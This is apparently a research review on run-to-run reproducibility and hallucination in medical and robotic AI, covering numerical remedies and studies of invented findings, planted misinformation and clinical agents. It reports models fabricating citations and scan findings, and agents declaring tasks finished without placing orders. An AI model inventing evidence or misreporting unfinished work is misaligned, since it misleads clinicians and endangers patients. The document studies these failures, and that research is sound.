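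Suppose x is the distance in metres between the robot's path and an obstacle's centre, negative to the left and positive to the right. People steered the robot one metre to the left (−1) in half of the demonstrations and one metre to the right (+1) in the other half. If the model has learned the ideal directions, a starting value of 0.4 becomes 0.30, 0.24, 0.35 and finally 1.00, so the robot passes on the right. A starting value of −0.4 sends it to the left. But a starting value of 0.01 ends at only 0.11, which sends the robot almost straight into the obstacle. About 4% of starting values end less than half a metre from the centre. These in-between movements follow from Soh and Lim's argument.

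Lowering the temperature would not help, because this process has no token probabilities to adjust. Fixing the starting noise makes the movement repeatable only if the input data and the rounding also stay the same. On a physical robot, the camera image and object positions are never exactly the same twice, so rollouts can still differ.

### Remedies and their cost

Engineers can reduce variation in the model's calculations by making the rounding errors smaller or by fixing the order of the additions. Running everything in FP32 makes the errors smaller, but takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which uses less memory than running everything in FP32 because it stores the model in BF16 and converts each set of weights to FP32 just before using it.

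Batch-invariant routines keep the order of additions the same for every batch size. For matrix multiplication, engineers choose one way of dividing the work and use it for every batch, which made this operation about 20% slower in Thinking Machines Lab's test. Attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, needs a different method because the number of earlier tokens keeps growing. A standard routine might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250 on a lightly loaded server and into fewer parts on a busy one. The batch-invariant version fixes the part size at 256, so it always divides them into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

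Neither method guarantees agreement between different chips. LayerCast makes differences rare, but Cooper and colleagues found that the chips still computed slightly different numbers. Their own system, ReproFuse, works as follows:

- It loads the 16-bit weights and converts them to FP32 inside the chip.
- It uses only basic arithmetic instructions that follow a published standard, and avoids the specialised matrix units.
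- It divides each sum according to the size of the calculation, without considering which division would be fastest on that chip.
- It adds the parts in a fixed order.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of batch-invariant routines in SGLang, an open-source program for running models on servers. The table compares the test results with those for the other remedies.

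| Remedy | Measured cost | Differences that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Full FP32 (Yuan and colleagues) | About twice the memory and time of BF16 | 2.2% of answers to 500 mathematics problems, across 12 configurations |
| LayerCast (Yuan and colleagues) | 34% less memory than full FP32 | Under 3.4% of answers |
| Batch-invariant routines (Thinking Machines Lab) | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 short texts | None in 1,000 repeats |
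| SGLang's deterministic mode (LMSYS) | 34% more time on average with two of its three attention routines | None in 50 trials of each test |
| ReproFuse (Cooper and colleagues) | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast | One problem in one of 12 combinations of model and test, across three GPUs |

ReproFuse's one failure came from an attention routine it does not control, and it did not change the final answer. ReproFuse has not yet been shown to work across chips from different manufacturers. LMSYS recommends SGLang's deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it is slower.

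### What providers offer

In late 2026, hospitals and robotics groups that run their own models can switch on batch invariance in two widely used open-source programs, vLLM and SGLang. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as a beta and lists the models on which developers have verified it, including DeepSeek-V3 and two small vision-language models. Operators should still test their own setup. Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried vLLM's initial version in *Batch-invariance* and found that outputs still varied for every small model they tested. They did not test the model for which the developers had claimed success. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode, also off by default. It also works with sampling, so operators can get different answers by changing the seed and repeat any answer by reusing its seed.

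Commercial providers promise less. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* says that users can get "(mostly) deterministic" outputs by fixing the seed and every other setting. Each response includes a system fingerprint, a code that helps users notice changes to the servers. Microsoft, which has a similar feature, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match. The seed setting may be disappearing. A user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that the company's newer Responses interface doesn't have one. Documentation from the software company LangChain describes the seed for Google's models as best-effort, without a guarantee. Anthropic's recent Opus models reject changes to the temperature and to two related settings that limit the choice to the most likely tokens.

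A hospital that needs to reproduce outputs exactly would therefore have to run an open-weight model itself. With a commercial model, it can save every output but may not be able to generate the same one again.

### Whether to force determinism

Joshi and colleagues argue that identical outputs should not be the default goal. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and a single fixed answer hides the model's uncertainty and rarer failures. Suppose a model recommends an unsafe dose in 1% of sampled runs. A tester who always takes the most probable token may never see the error, but 300 independent samples would have about a 95% chance of revealing it. In their experiments, models that seemed perfectly reliable on a standard prompt often failed when the researchers reworded it. Joshi and colleagues would rather keep the proportions of different answers stable across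 hardware and server load, and the meaning of answers stable even when the wording varies.

This is a good argument against testing a model with one run per question, but a weaker one against batch-invariant arithmetic, which also works with sampling. A tester using SGLang could draw 300 answers with 300 different seeds, find the unsafe dose in one of them, and reproduce that answer the next day. Joshi and colleagues themselves accept that exact repeatability is extremely valuable for debugging and some audits.

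Cooper and colleagues say that regulated industries such as healthcare must be able to replay a model's exact response for auditing. A saved output records what the model wrote, but replay helps investigators find out why. If an AI scribe gave a patient her sister's penicillin allergy, they could delete the sentence about the sister from the transcript and see whether the false entry disappears. Without repeatability, the entry might disappear by chance, so they would have to run both versions many times and compare the results.

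To replay the scribe's output, the hospital would need a record of the full prompt (including the date and any retrieved documents), the model version, the settings, the seed, the software version and the type of GPU. To replay a robot's actions, investigators would also need the camera images, the robot's state and the starting noise for each action chunk.

A repeatable answer can still be wrong. Suppose the two birthplaces in the Feynman test had been a right and a wrong dose, with 992 runs giving the right one and 8 the wrong one. Fixing the order of additions would make every run of that prompt give the same dose, so either none or all of the 1,000 answers would be wrong.

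## Tests of medical models on text and images

Hallucination is easiest to measure when the researcher already knows the answer. If a question names a blood test that does not exist, or asks about a scan that nobody attached, any detailed reply is invented, and experts do not have to decide which answer is correct. Such questions also make many of the experiments artificial, so their error rates cannot be directly applied to clinics.

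### General and medical models on text

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, tested seven general-purpose models and four specialised for medicine on seven tasks from the Med-HALT benchmark. Three of the tasks test reasoning by requiring the model to judge a suggested answer that may be wrong, notice that none of the listed options is correct, or recognise that a question is nonsense. The other four test memory of the medical literature, for example by giving the title of a paper and asking for its PubMed link.

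The general models gave hallucination-free responses in a median of 76.6% of cases, compared with 51.3% for the medical models. This gap would not have shown up in examination scores. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) compares it with results on questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, where medical models scored 88.7% and general models 85.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

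The same paper suggests that general models hallucinate less because broader training data makes them better calibrated. This may be true, but the comparison by Kim and colleagues cannot isolate the effect of medical training, because specialised models such as MedGemma are much smaller than Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best general models in the test. Size could explain much of the difference in hallucination.

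Commercial products give a somewhat fairer comparison. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared two widely used clinical assistants, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models on 1,000 test items, and the general models did better. According to heise online's *Medicine*, the version published in Nature Medicine in June 2026 reached the same result in all three areas tested, using GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These tests graded overall answer quality, so they support the advantage of general models but do not confirm the size of the hallucination gap.

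Med-HALT is designed to expose hallucination, but its standard score gives models little reason to abstain. The score gives 1 point for a correct answer and deducts 0.25 for an incorrect one, with no separate score for "I don't know". On a question with five options, a blind guess therefore breaks even on average (0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0), while declining to answer gains nothing. Kalai and colleagues found the same problem in general tests.

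### Step-by-step reasoning

Kim and colleagues also added "Let's think step by step" to each question, which prompts a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. This significantly reduced hallucination in 86.4% of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 87.6% to more than 97%. Writing out the steps may help a model detect and correct mistakes before it gives an answer.

Physicians traced 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, and fewer to gaps in knowledge. In one example, a model wrongly listed an irregular pulse among a patient's findings in the emergency department. The proofs about facts that appear only once in training do not cover mistakes like this, because the correct information was in the case record the model had just received.

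More reasoning does not always make a model more accurate. *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* tested four models on analysing the causes of safety incidents. OpenAI's o3, which is built to reason at length, gave fabricated or inaccurate information in 61% of cases, compared with 32% for the older GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before it answers, had the lowest rate, at 11%. A hospital would have to test the particular model on the particular task, because reasoning models had both the lowest and the highest rates.

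*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* checked citations that three models supplied on topics in neurocritical care. Grok-4 had completely fabricated 50% of its citations and GPT-5.3 had fabricated 27%, though the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The paper's relative risks imply a rate of about 8% for DeepSeek-V3.

### One false detail in an ordinary case

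Clinical records contain mistakes, so it matters whether a model accepts them as true. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient descriptions for *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, planting one fabricated detail in each. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". A model failed if it accepted the detail or elaborated on it.

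Six models answered every case under three conditions, producing 5,400 outputs: with default settings, with a one-line warning that some of the information might be inaccurate, and at a temperature of zero. Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82% across the models. The warning lowered the average from 66% to 44%. Setting the temperature to zero brought no significant improvement; it makes a model give its most probable answer more consistently, whether or not that answer is correct.

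The group later repeated the test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). They found that GPT-5 adopted the fabricated detail more often than GPT-4o had, but that a warning reduced its errors far more. The software vendor Respan lists the study as published in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. The GPT-4o figure with a warning comes from Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025).

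| Model | Hallucination rate without a warning | With a warning | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% | 88% |

GPT-5 usually answered as if everything in the case were true, but adding a one-line warning removed most of the errors, so the model could evidently detect most of the fabrications. A hospital can easily reduce such errors by putting a warning in the instructions that accompany every request. But every test case contained a false detail, so the tests did not measure how often the warning makes a model reject a genuine but unusual finding, such as a rare disease or a new laboratory test. A hospital would want to measure that before relying on the warning.

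GPT-5 did much better in another test of planted misinformation. *AdversaRiskQA* (2026) put false claims into questions from high-risk fields, and GPT-5 maintained high accuracy. The 80-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 had the highest average accuracy, 94.7%, excluding meaningless responses. The two tests may have produced different results because they planted different kinds of false information. A model can contradict a false claim about a real drug using what it learned in training, but its training data probably contained no text stating that serum neurostatin does not exist.

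Where a false statement appears also matters. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study in which researchers at the New York hospital system gave nine models more than a million prompts. Some prompts were real hospital discharge summaries with one fabricated recommendation added, others were health myths from Reddit, and the rest came from 300 short clinical scenarios. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios* reports that the models accepted the misinformation in 32% of the original prompts. One altered summary advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models did not flag the advice as unsafe.

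These rates count every accepted falsehood equally. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) object in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* that an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol would lead a clinician to do very different things. They gave five models 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which named something that does not exist, and sorted the errors by their likely consequences. Their objection also applies to the planted-detail tests, because repeating the name of a fictitious symptom might waste a doctor's time, while recommending treatment for it could injure the patient.

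### Scans that nobody attached

In *Mirage*, a study from Stanford University, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models questions about images in 20 categories, including medicine, but left out the images. They counted a response as a "mirage" if the model described the missing image without expressing any doubt or saying that it was making an assumption.

All the leading models that Asadi and colleagues tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. With added instructions of the kind often used in benchmark tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers distinguish mirages from hallucinations because in a mirage the model invents the whole input, not just a detail of it. In both cases, the output is plausible but nothing in the input supports it.

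The invented medical images tended to show disease. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five types of missing image, 200 times each: chest X-rays, brain MRI scans, heart tracings, pathology slides and photographs of skin. "Normal" and no diagnosis were both among the most frequent results, but diseases were more common in total. They included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours. If a photograph of a mole fails to upload, a patient could receive a confident diagnosis of skin cancer.

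*CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports a much lower rate in a test at Carnegie Mellon University. Siddharth Vohra, a master's student, asked Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini about missing chest X-rays, brain scans and skin images for 12 simulated patients. The models invented a diagnosis in 18% of about 11,700 responses and declined to answer in the other 82%.

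The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because Vohra counted diagnoses while Asadi and colleagues counted any confident description. The Stanford results also show that the rate depends strongly on the wording of the request. The rates behind Vohra's average also varied widely between patients. Claude named melanoma in nearly every response to a 65-year-old white man asking about a mole, and GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, an uncommon inflammatory disease, for about 77% of young Black patients with chest X-ray questions. Without an image, the models evidently relied on associations between diseases and demographic groups.

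Ordinary software can prevent the simplest version of this failure by blocking any question about an image unless a readable file is attached, but this check does not stop a model from relying on the same associations when the image is present.

### Benchmark scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues next asked how much of a model's benchmark score depends on seeing the images. They defined a "mirage score":

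mirage score = accuracy without the images ÷ accuracy with the images.

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly with the images and 45% without them, its mirage score is 75%, and the images have added only 15 percentage points. The researchers calculated this score for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two generations of Gemini Pro on six popular benchmarks, three of them medical. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

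Random guessing accounts for part of the mirage score. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives 25%, so a model that scores 60% with images would have a mirage score of about 42% even if the questions contained no clues. The reported scores are well above that. Patients' symptoms and ages provide legitimate clues, and the way people write questions and wrong options provides others. Mentioning the benchmark's name also raised the models' accuracy, which suggests they had learned its patterns, or even some of its questions, during training.

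To test how well a model could do using only such clues, the researchers trained a small text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On a separate set of test questions, the model beat every leading multimodal model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

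This makes a high score weak evidence that the leading models use the images they are given, though it does not prove that they ignore them. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Capabilities of GPT-5 on Multimodal Medical Reasoning*, found that on the image questions of MedXpertQA, one of the six benchmarks in the Stanford study, GPT-5 outscored human experts who were still in training. Part of that lead could come from reading the text of the questions well.

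To find questions that can be answered without the image, developers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this method misses some of these questions. GPT-5.1 scored lower when they asked it to guess than when they let it behave as if the image were there. They suggest an explicit request to guess makes the model more conservative. A better check is to ask the same question with and without the image and compare the answers. If the answers hardly change, the model is not basing them on the image.

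### Real scans with known diagnoses

In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, radiologists at University Hospital Aachen in Germany, tested seven models on images from 180 X-ray, CT and MRI studies with confirmed diagnoses. They took from each study the single image that showed the disease most clearly. Each model interpreted every image twice, once with no other information and once with the patient's age, sex and main complaint. Two radiologists then checked the interpretations for findings that were not in the image and for mistakes about the type of scan or the part of the body.

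The models hallucinated at least once in 74.4% of the 2,520 assessments. Almost all of these errors were invented findings; the models confused the type of scan or the body part in only 4.6% of assessments. Gemini 2.0 had the lowest hallucination rate, 51.7%, and Perplexity AI the highest, 82.8%. LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, was correct in 10.6% of assessments, only slightly more often than the general model LLaVA, at 8.1%.

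Adding the patient's details raised diagnostic accuracy from 10.6% to 24.0% and lowered the rate of invented findings from 81.4% to 67.4%. The improvement may have little to do with the images. The models often justified their diagnoses with the symptoms or the patient's age, without referring to any specific feature of the scan. This fits the Stanford finding that models can earn much of a benchmark score from text alone.

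The radiologists also judged whether the findings a model described fit its diagnosis, regardless of whether those findings were visible in the image. Gemini 2.0's findings fit in 95.6% of cases, but its diagnosis was right in only 29.2% of all assessments. A doctor who checked only that the findings supported the diagnosis, without checking them against the image, would therefore have accepted many wrong answers.

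The Aachen team used the models between December 2024 and March 2025, and newer models do not necessarily invent fewer findings. In another comparison, GPT-5 invented more than its predecessor GPT-4V, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast on clinical readiness of ChatGPT-5*. The share of examinations with at least one invented finding rose from 46.8% with GPT-4V to 60% with GPT-5, and for CT from 51.5% to 73.8%. Omissions rose from 16.2% to 22.2%. GPT-5 was slightly better at identifying disease on X-rays, but its accuracy on CT was 30.1%, compared with 36.4% for GPT-4V.

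### How high scores and invention can coexist

These results seem hard to reconcile with reports of AI systems that diagnose better than doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 preprint from Microsoft, is the most striking of these reports. It turns 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive exercises. A physician or an AI system starts with a short summary and has to ask for further details. A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model act as a panel of physicians that proposes diagnoses and chooses the next question or test.

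In the preprint, MAI-DxO with OpenAI's o3 as its language model reached the right diagnosis 80% of the time, compared with 20% for generalist physicians. The physicians had to work without the outside resources doctors normally have, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary practice.

A study published in Science in April 2026 used real cases from a Boston emergency department. The researchers graded diagnoses at three points between triage and hospital admission. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors. Strong diagnostic performance therefore extends beyond simulated cases.

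A model can achieve such results and still hallucinate often, because an accuracy score marks only the final diagnosis, while a hallucination rate counts unsupported statements anywhere in the answer. Suppose a system with 80% accuracy gives ten supporting statements for each diagnosis, and each statement has an independent 3% chance of being invented. About 26% of its explanations will then contain at least one invented statement (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

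Missing evidence also barely affects average accuracy. If the scan is absent in 1 of every 100 cases, a system that invents findings for all of them loses at most one percentage point of accuracy, and may lose less because some of its guesses will be right. Researchers will see this failure only if they remove scans on purpose and count how often the system reports that one is missing.

MAI-DxO also has an advantage over the models in the Stanford test because its task is to ask for missing information. A model that is asked "What does this X-ray show?" without an X-ray has to recognize that the image is missing before it can ask for it. Good performance on MAI-DxO's task is therefore little evidence of how a model will respond to a question that wrongly assumes an image was provided.

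An accuracy score does not show which answers are wrong. With o3, MAI-DxO was wrong 20% of the time. If its wrong diagnoses came with explanations as coherent as those Gemini 2.0 gave in Aachen, a doctor would have trouble telling them from the correct ones.

### Newer models and ordinary use

Tests of this kind usually appear after developers have replaced the models in them.

| Test | Newest models with reported results | Date of testing or publication |
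|---|---|---|
| Radiology images (von der Stück and colleagues) | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Tested December 2024 to March 2025 |
| Med-HALT tasks (Kim and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, MedGemma | 2025 |
| Planted details (Omar and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 2025 |
| Missing images (Asadi and colleagues) | GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | 2026 |
| Clinical tools and general models (heise online) | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | June 2026 |

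By December 2026, newer models from the same companies had superseded all of these general-purpose models, and none of the hallucination rates above is for a model released since the middle of the year. Newer models may well do better, but GPT-5 did worse than its predecessors on both planted details and radiology images, and Asadi and colleagues found that the latest version of a model sometimes had a higher mirage rate than older ones. A hospital should therefore repeat such tests whenever its supplier changes the model.

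Even a current test would not show how often the failure occurs in practice. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies that tried to confuse medical models. Only 11 used questions that a clinician might plausibly ask in routine work. The reviewers classed the 300 cases with planted details as implausible because the researchers had set out to deceive the models.

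That judgement is fair for an invented symptom, but less so for false information in general. Real records contain misheard drug names and diagnoses copied from the wrong patient, and a model that accepts an invented test might accept these too. The experiment cannot measure how often such errors occur in real records. Suppose one record in 200 contains one, and a model adopts 65% of them, as GPT-5 did when given no warning. The model would then repeat a false detail in about 3 of every 1,000 records. If one record in 20 contained such an error, it would do so in about 33.

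Examination-style cases also differ from ordinary practice because someone has already selected the relevant facts and, in Aachen, the most revealing image. Nearly every case has a diagnosis to find, so a tendency to report disease lowers a model's score only slightly. Among mostly healthy patients, the same tendency would produce false alarms. The 74.4% rate from Aachen cannot be used to predict how many, because the researchers chose images that clearly showed an abnormality.

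## Repeated-run experiments on clinical tasks

To test repeatability, researchers run a model many times on the same case and compare the outputs with each other. They can do this without knowing the right answer. If one output recommends discharging the patient and another recommends intensive care, at least one of them is wrong.

### Measuring agreement

A model that assesses the same emergency patient five times might recommend a CT scan in four runs and discharge in the fifth. The simplest measure of this variability is whether any runs differed, but the result depends on the number of runs. If each run has a 10% chance of recommending discharge and otherwise recommends a CT scan, five runs will include both recommendations about 41% of the time, and ten runs about 65%.

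Pairwise disagreement, the share of pairs of runs that give different answers, avoids this problem. Five runs make ten pairs, and the discharge run differs from the other run in four of them, so the disagreement is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. A three-to-two split gives 0.6. The expected value does not depend on the number of runs, so researchers can compare studies that used different numbers of runs.

Pairwise disagreement doesn't measure whether the answers are right. To include correctness, researchers can calculate the chance that all k runs on a case succeed. If a model is right in 95% of runs, and its errors are independent and equally likely on every case, the chance that all ten of ten runs are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If the model instead always failed on the same 5% of cases, it would get all ten runs right on the other 95%.

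### Triage as a measuring instrument

Manufacturers check their measuring instruments with a gauge study, in which several inspectors each measure the same parts several times with the same gauge. Some of the variation in the measurements reflects real differences between the parts. Variation when one inspector remeasures the same part comes from the gauge, and variation between inspectors comes from how they use it.

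*Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* (Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to GPT-4 in September 2023. The parts were 391 simulated disaster victims, the inspectors were nine prompts written independently by disaster doctors, and the gauge was the model. GPT-4 had to assign each victim one of four colours: red for immediate treatment, yellow for delayed treatment, green for people who can walk and black for those unlikely to survive. Ten runs of every combination produced 35,190 results.

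Differences between patients accounted for 81% of the variation, which is desirable because their injuries differed. The model's own variation accounted for 14% and the wording of the prompt for 4.2%. Franc and colleagues cite industrial guidelines under which a measuring instrument is adequate only for low-risk uses if the instrument and its users together contribute 10% to 30% of the variation.

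These shares don't show how serious some of the disagreements were. All ten runs gave the same colour for only 49.3% of prompt-patient combinations, and for 2.8% the runs included both red and black. The share for wording was only 4.2%, but accuracy ranged from 47% with the worst prompt to 72% with the best. The most repeatable prompt was right just 54% of the time, the second-lowest accuracy of the nine prompts.

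Franc and colleagues also had two specialists in disaster medicine triage the patients independently, and the two chose the same colour for 88.2% of them. This can't be compared directly with the 49.3% for GPT-4, because ten results have more chances to differ than two. If every patient had the same chance of an odd result, 49.3% would correspond to two runs disagreeing about 13% of the time. The variation was probably concentrated in the harder patients, which would make the true rate of disagreement between two runs higher. GPT-4 therefore seems to have disagreed with itself at least as often as one specialist disagreed with the other. It would have been fairer to ask each specialist to triage the same patients twice.

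GPT-4 is now obsolete, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the method works for any model.

### Wording, meaning and decisions

Free-text answers are harder to compare than triage colours. In *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) put 100 consumer health questions to five small models ten times each. At a temperature of 0.2, between 76% and 99% of each model's answers had unique wording, but an automatic measure of similarity in meaning averaged 0.94 to 0.97 out of 1.

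The score of 0.95 in the second result does not rule out a difference that matters, because this kind of measure evidently stays high even when answers are flawed. It gave 0.84 to 0.85 when Buskila compared the models' answers with reference answers, although another model, acting as judge, gave them average marks of only 0.45 to 0.76 for correctness and safety.

Shyr and colleagues used a similar measure of meaning for diagnosis. They ran three models 100 times on each of 608 cases with each of five prompts, for 912,000 outputs. They converted each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaged the similarity of all pairs. A second score measures how concentrated the model's probabilities were among the 30 most likely tokens at each step. The score is 1 if one token always has all the probability, about 0.80 if two tokens always share it equally, and 0 if all 30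 do.

Answers varied less between prompts for real cases of rare disease than for examination questions. Shyr and colleagues suggest that the length and detail of the real cases may have narrowed the possible answers. GPT-4's consistency was unrelated to its accuracy on the examination questions, except when the prompt asked for intuitive reasoning. With that prompt, GPT-4 spread its probabilities less widely when its diagnosis was correct.

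Their second score has a weakness for comparing prompts because it compares only the average spread. A model that was equally uncertain under two prompts would get a perfect score even if it gave a different diagnosis for each.

Variation in a model's output matters to a patient if it changes the advice. In *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, Lee (2026) asked three models for exercise programmes for six people, 20 times each, at a temperature of zero.

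| Model | Share of prescriptions with distinct text | Average similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.955 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.5% | 0.950 |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini had nearly the same similarity score for different reasons. GPT-4.1 never wrote the same prescription twice, but its prescriptions were close in meaning, while Gemini often repeated a prescription word for word.

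Neither column shows whether the recommended exercise was the same, but Lee also classified its intensity. Claude wrote 20 strength-training plans for each of two healthy adults. Of the 40 plans, 6 were low intensity, 30 moderate and 4 high, so at least one adult must have received different intensities in response to identical requests. Some of this variation may come from the classification, because Lee also used Claude to extract and label the prescriptions.

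### Agents that write orders

An AI agent can act on a patient's record as well as describe it. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents place the same orders when they repeat a task. They used MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system with de-identified data from about 100 real patients. The agent looks up results, sends orders as structured requests, and either passes or fails the task.

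The researchers chose 50 tasks that can involve writing to the record, such as entering a blood pressure, referring a patient to a surgeon or ordering potassium if the last result was low. They ran each task five times with each of two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, at each of two temperatures, 0.05 and 0.7, for a total of 1,000 runs. The models were small, at about 4 and 8 billion parameters, and were compressed to four bits per parameter to run on one consumer graphics card.

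Two orders counted as the same only if their contents and their destination in the record system matched. The table counts groups of five identical runs.

| | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with at least one order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order present in some runs and absent in others | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
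| Different code, value, drug or dose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Orders differed but the verdict did not | 3 | 10 | 3 | 22 |
| Average pairwise disagreement | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.78 |

With Llama at the higher temperature, the orders differed between runs in all 43 groups of repeated runs that included orders. In one task, the patient's blood pressure was 118/77. One run entered "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure (the first number). Another entered 118 under the code for diastolic pressure (the second number), and a third entered 77 there. A diastolic pressure of 118 would suggest severe hypertension. In a task about magnesium, one run ordered a gram of the drug and another only recorded an observation.

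Missing orders were easy to overlook. In the 26 groups where Llama placed an order in only some runs, 72 runs had no order, and 61 of those ended with the agent declaring the task finished. Some of these runs may have been correct, because three of the five kinds of task call for an order only under certain conditions.

The agents sent other orders to the wrong address in the record system. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same order to both addresses on the actual server, it accepted one and rejected the other. The benchmark never forwards orders to the server, and it reported success to the agents for both addresses.

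In 22 of Llama's 43 groups, the benchmark gave all five runs the same failing verdict even though their orders differed. A developer who looked only at the verdicts would conclude that the agent was failing consistently and might look for one fault when there were several.

The study does not show that capable agents behave this way. The two models passed only 18% to 31% of runs on average, and an agent never passed all five runs in a group while changing the clinical content of its orders. Many failures also arose because the agents had to write web requests themselves. A later version of MedAgentBench provides tools for this, and GPT-4.1 succeeded on 91% of its tasks.

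Compression does not fully explain the results. In a repeat of the Qwen test at 0.7 with eight bits per parameter, all ten groups that had differed before did so again. No orders were misdirected this time, but all ten groups had runs with missing orders, up from four.

### Larger models and narrower tasks

*ClinSeekAgent* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports steadier scores from a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model searched patient records and X-rays to answer 2,789 questions, such as which drugs or tests would come next, and the researchers ran the whole set five times. The overall score had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points across the five runs. Scores on individual questions also agreed closely between runs, at 0.87 to 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

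However, runs with equal scores can give different answers. Wu and colleagues used F1, which combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model listed. If a patient's next two drugs are an antibiotic and a diuretic, a run that lists only the antibiotic and a run that lists only the diuretic both get an F1 of 0.67.

Narrow tasks leave less room for variation. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) had open models label radiology reports for changes over time. The F1 scores had standard deviations of at most 0.7 points across five runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues sampled answers to three clinical prompts 20 times. Open questions about treatment and urgent care produced 14 to 20 different texts, but a request to copy one laboratory value from a note produced one text from one model and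 three from the other. A hospital that wants consistent output could therefore ask for a value or a choice from a list where the task allows it.

### The same case in different words

Doctors and patients describe the same problem in many ways, so a useful model should also give the same answer when only the wording changes. To test this, researchers must first make sure the new wording has the same meaning. Automatic similarity scores are unreliable for this because sentences with opposite meanings, such as "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain", can share most of their words.

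Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, used a stricter check. They had a model reword 200 multiple-choice medical questions in ten ways each. Three other models then checked whether each rewording and its original implied each other. They kept a rewording if at least two of the three models found that it passed in both directions. After further checks by two language models and a clinician, 1,761 of the 2,000 rewordings remained.

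Sixteen open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters answered the questions. Each model's answer was always its most probable option, so none of the variation came from sampling. Depending on the model and the question set, 7% to 17% of rewordings changed the answer on average. For 15% to 37% of questions, at least one rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. The second range is higher partly because each question had about nine rewordings, any of which could change the result.

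Rephrasing the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones were among the most disruptive changes, while expanding abbreviations mattered less. Sensitivity to everyday terms is a problem for any tool that serves both doctors and patients, because patients will use those terms. Medical training did not reliably make models more consistent.

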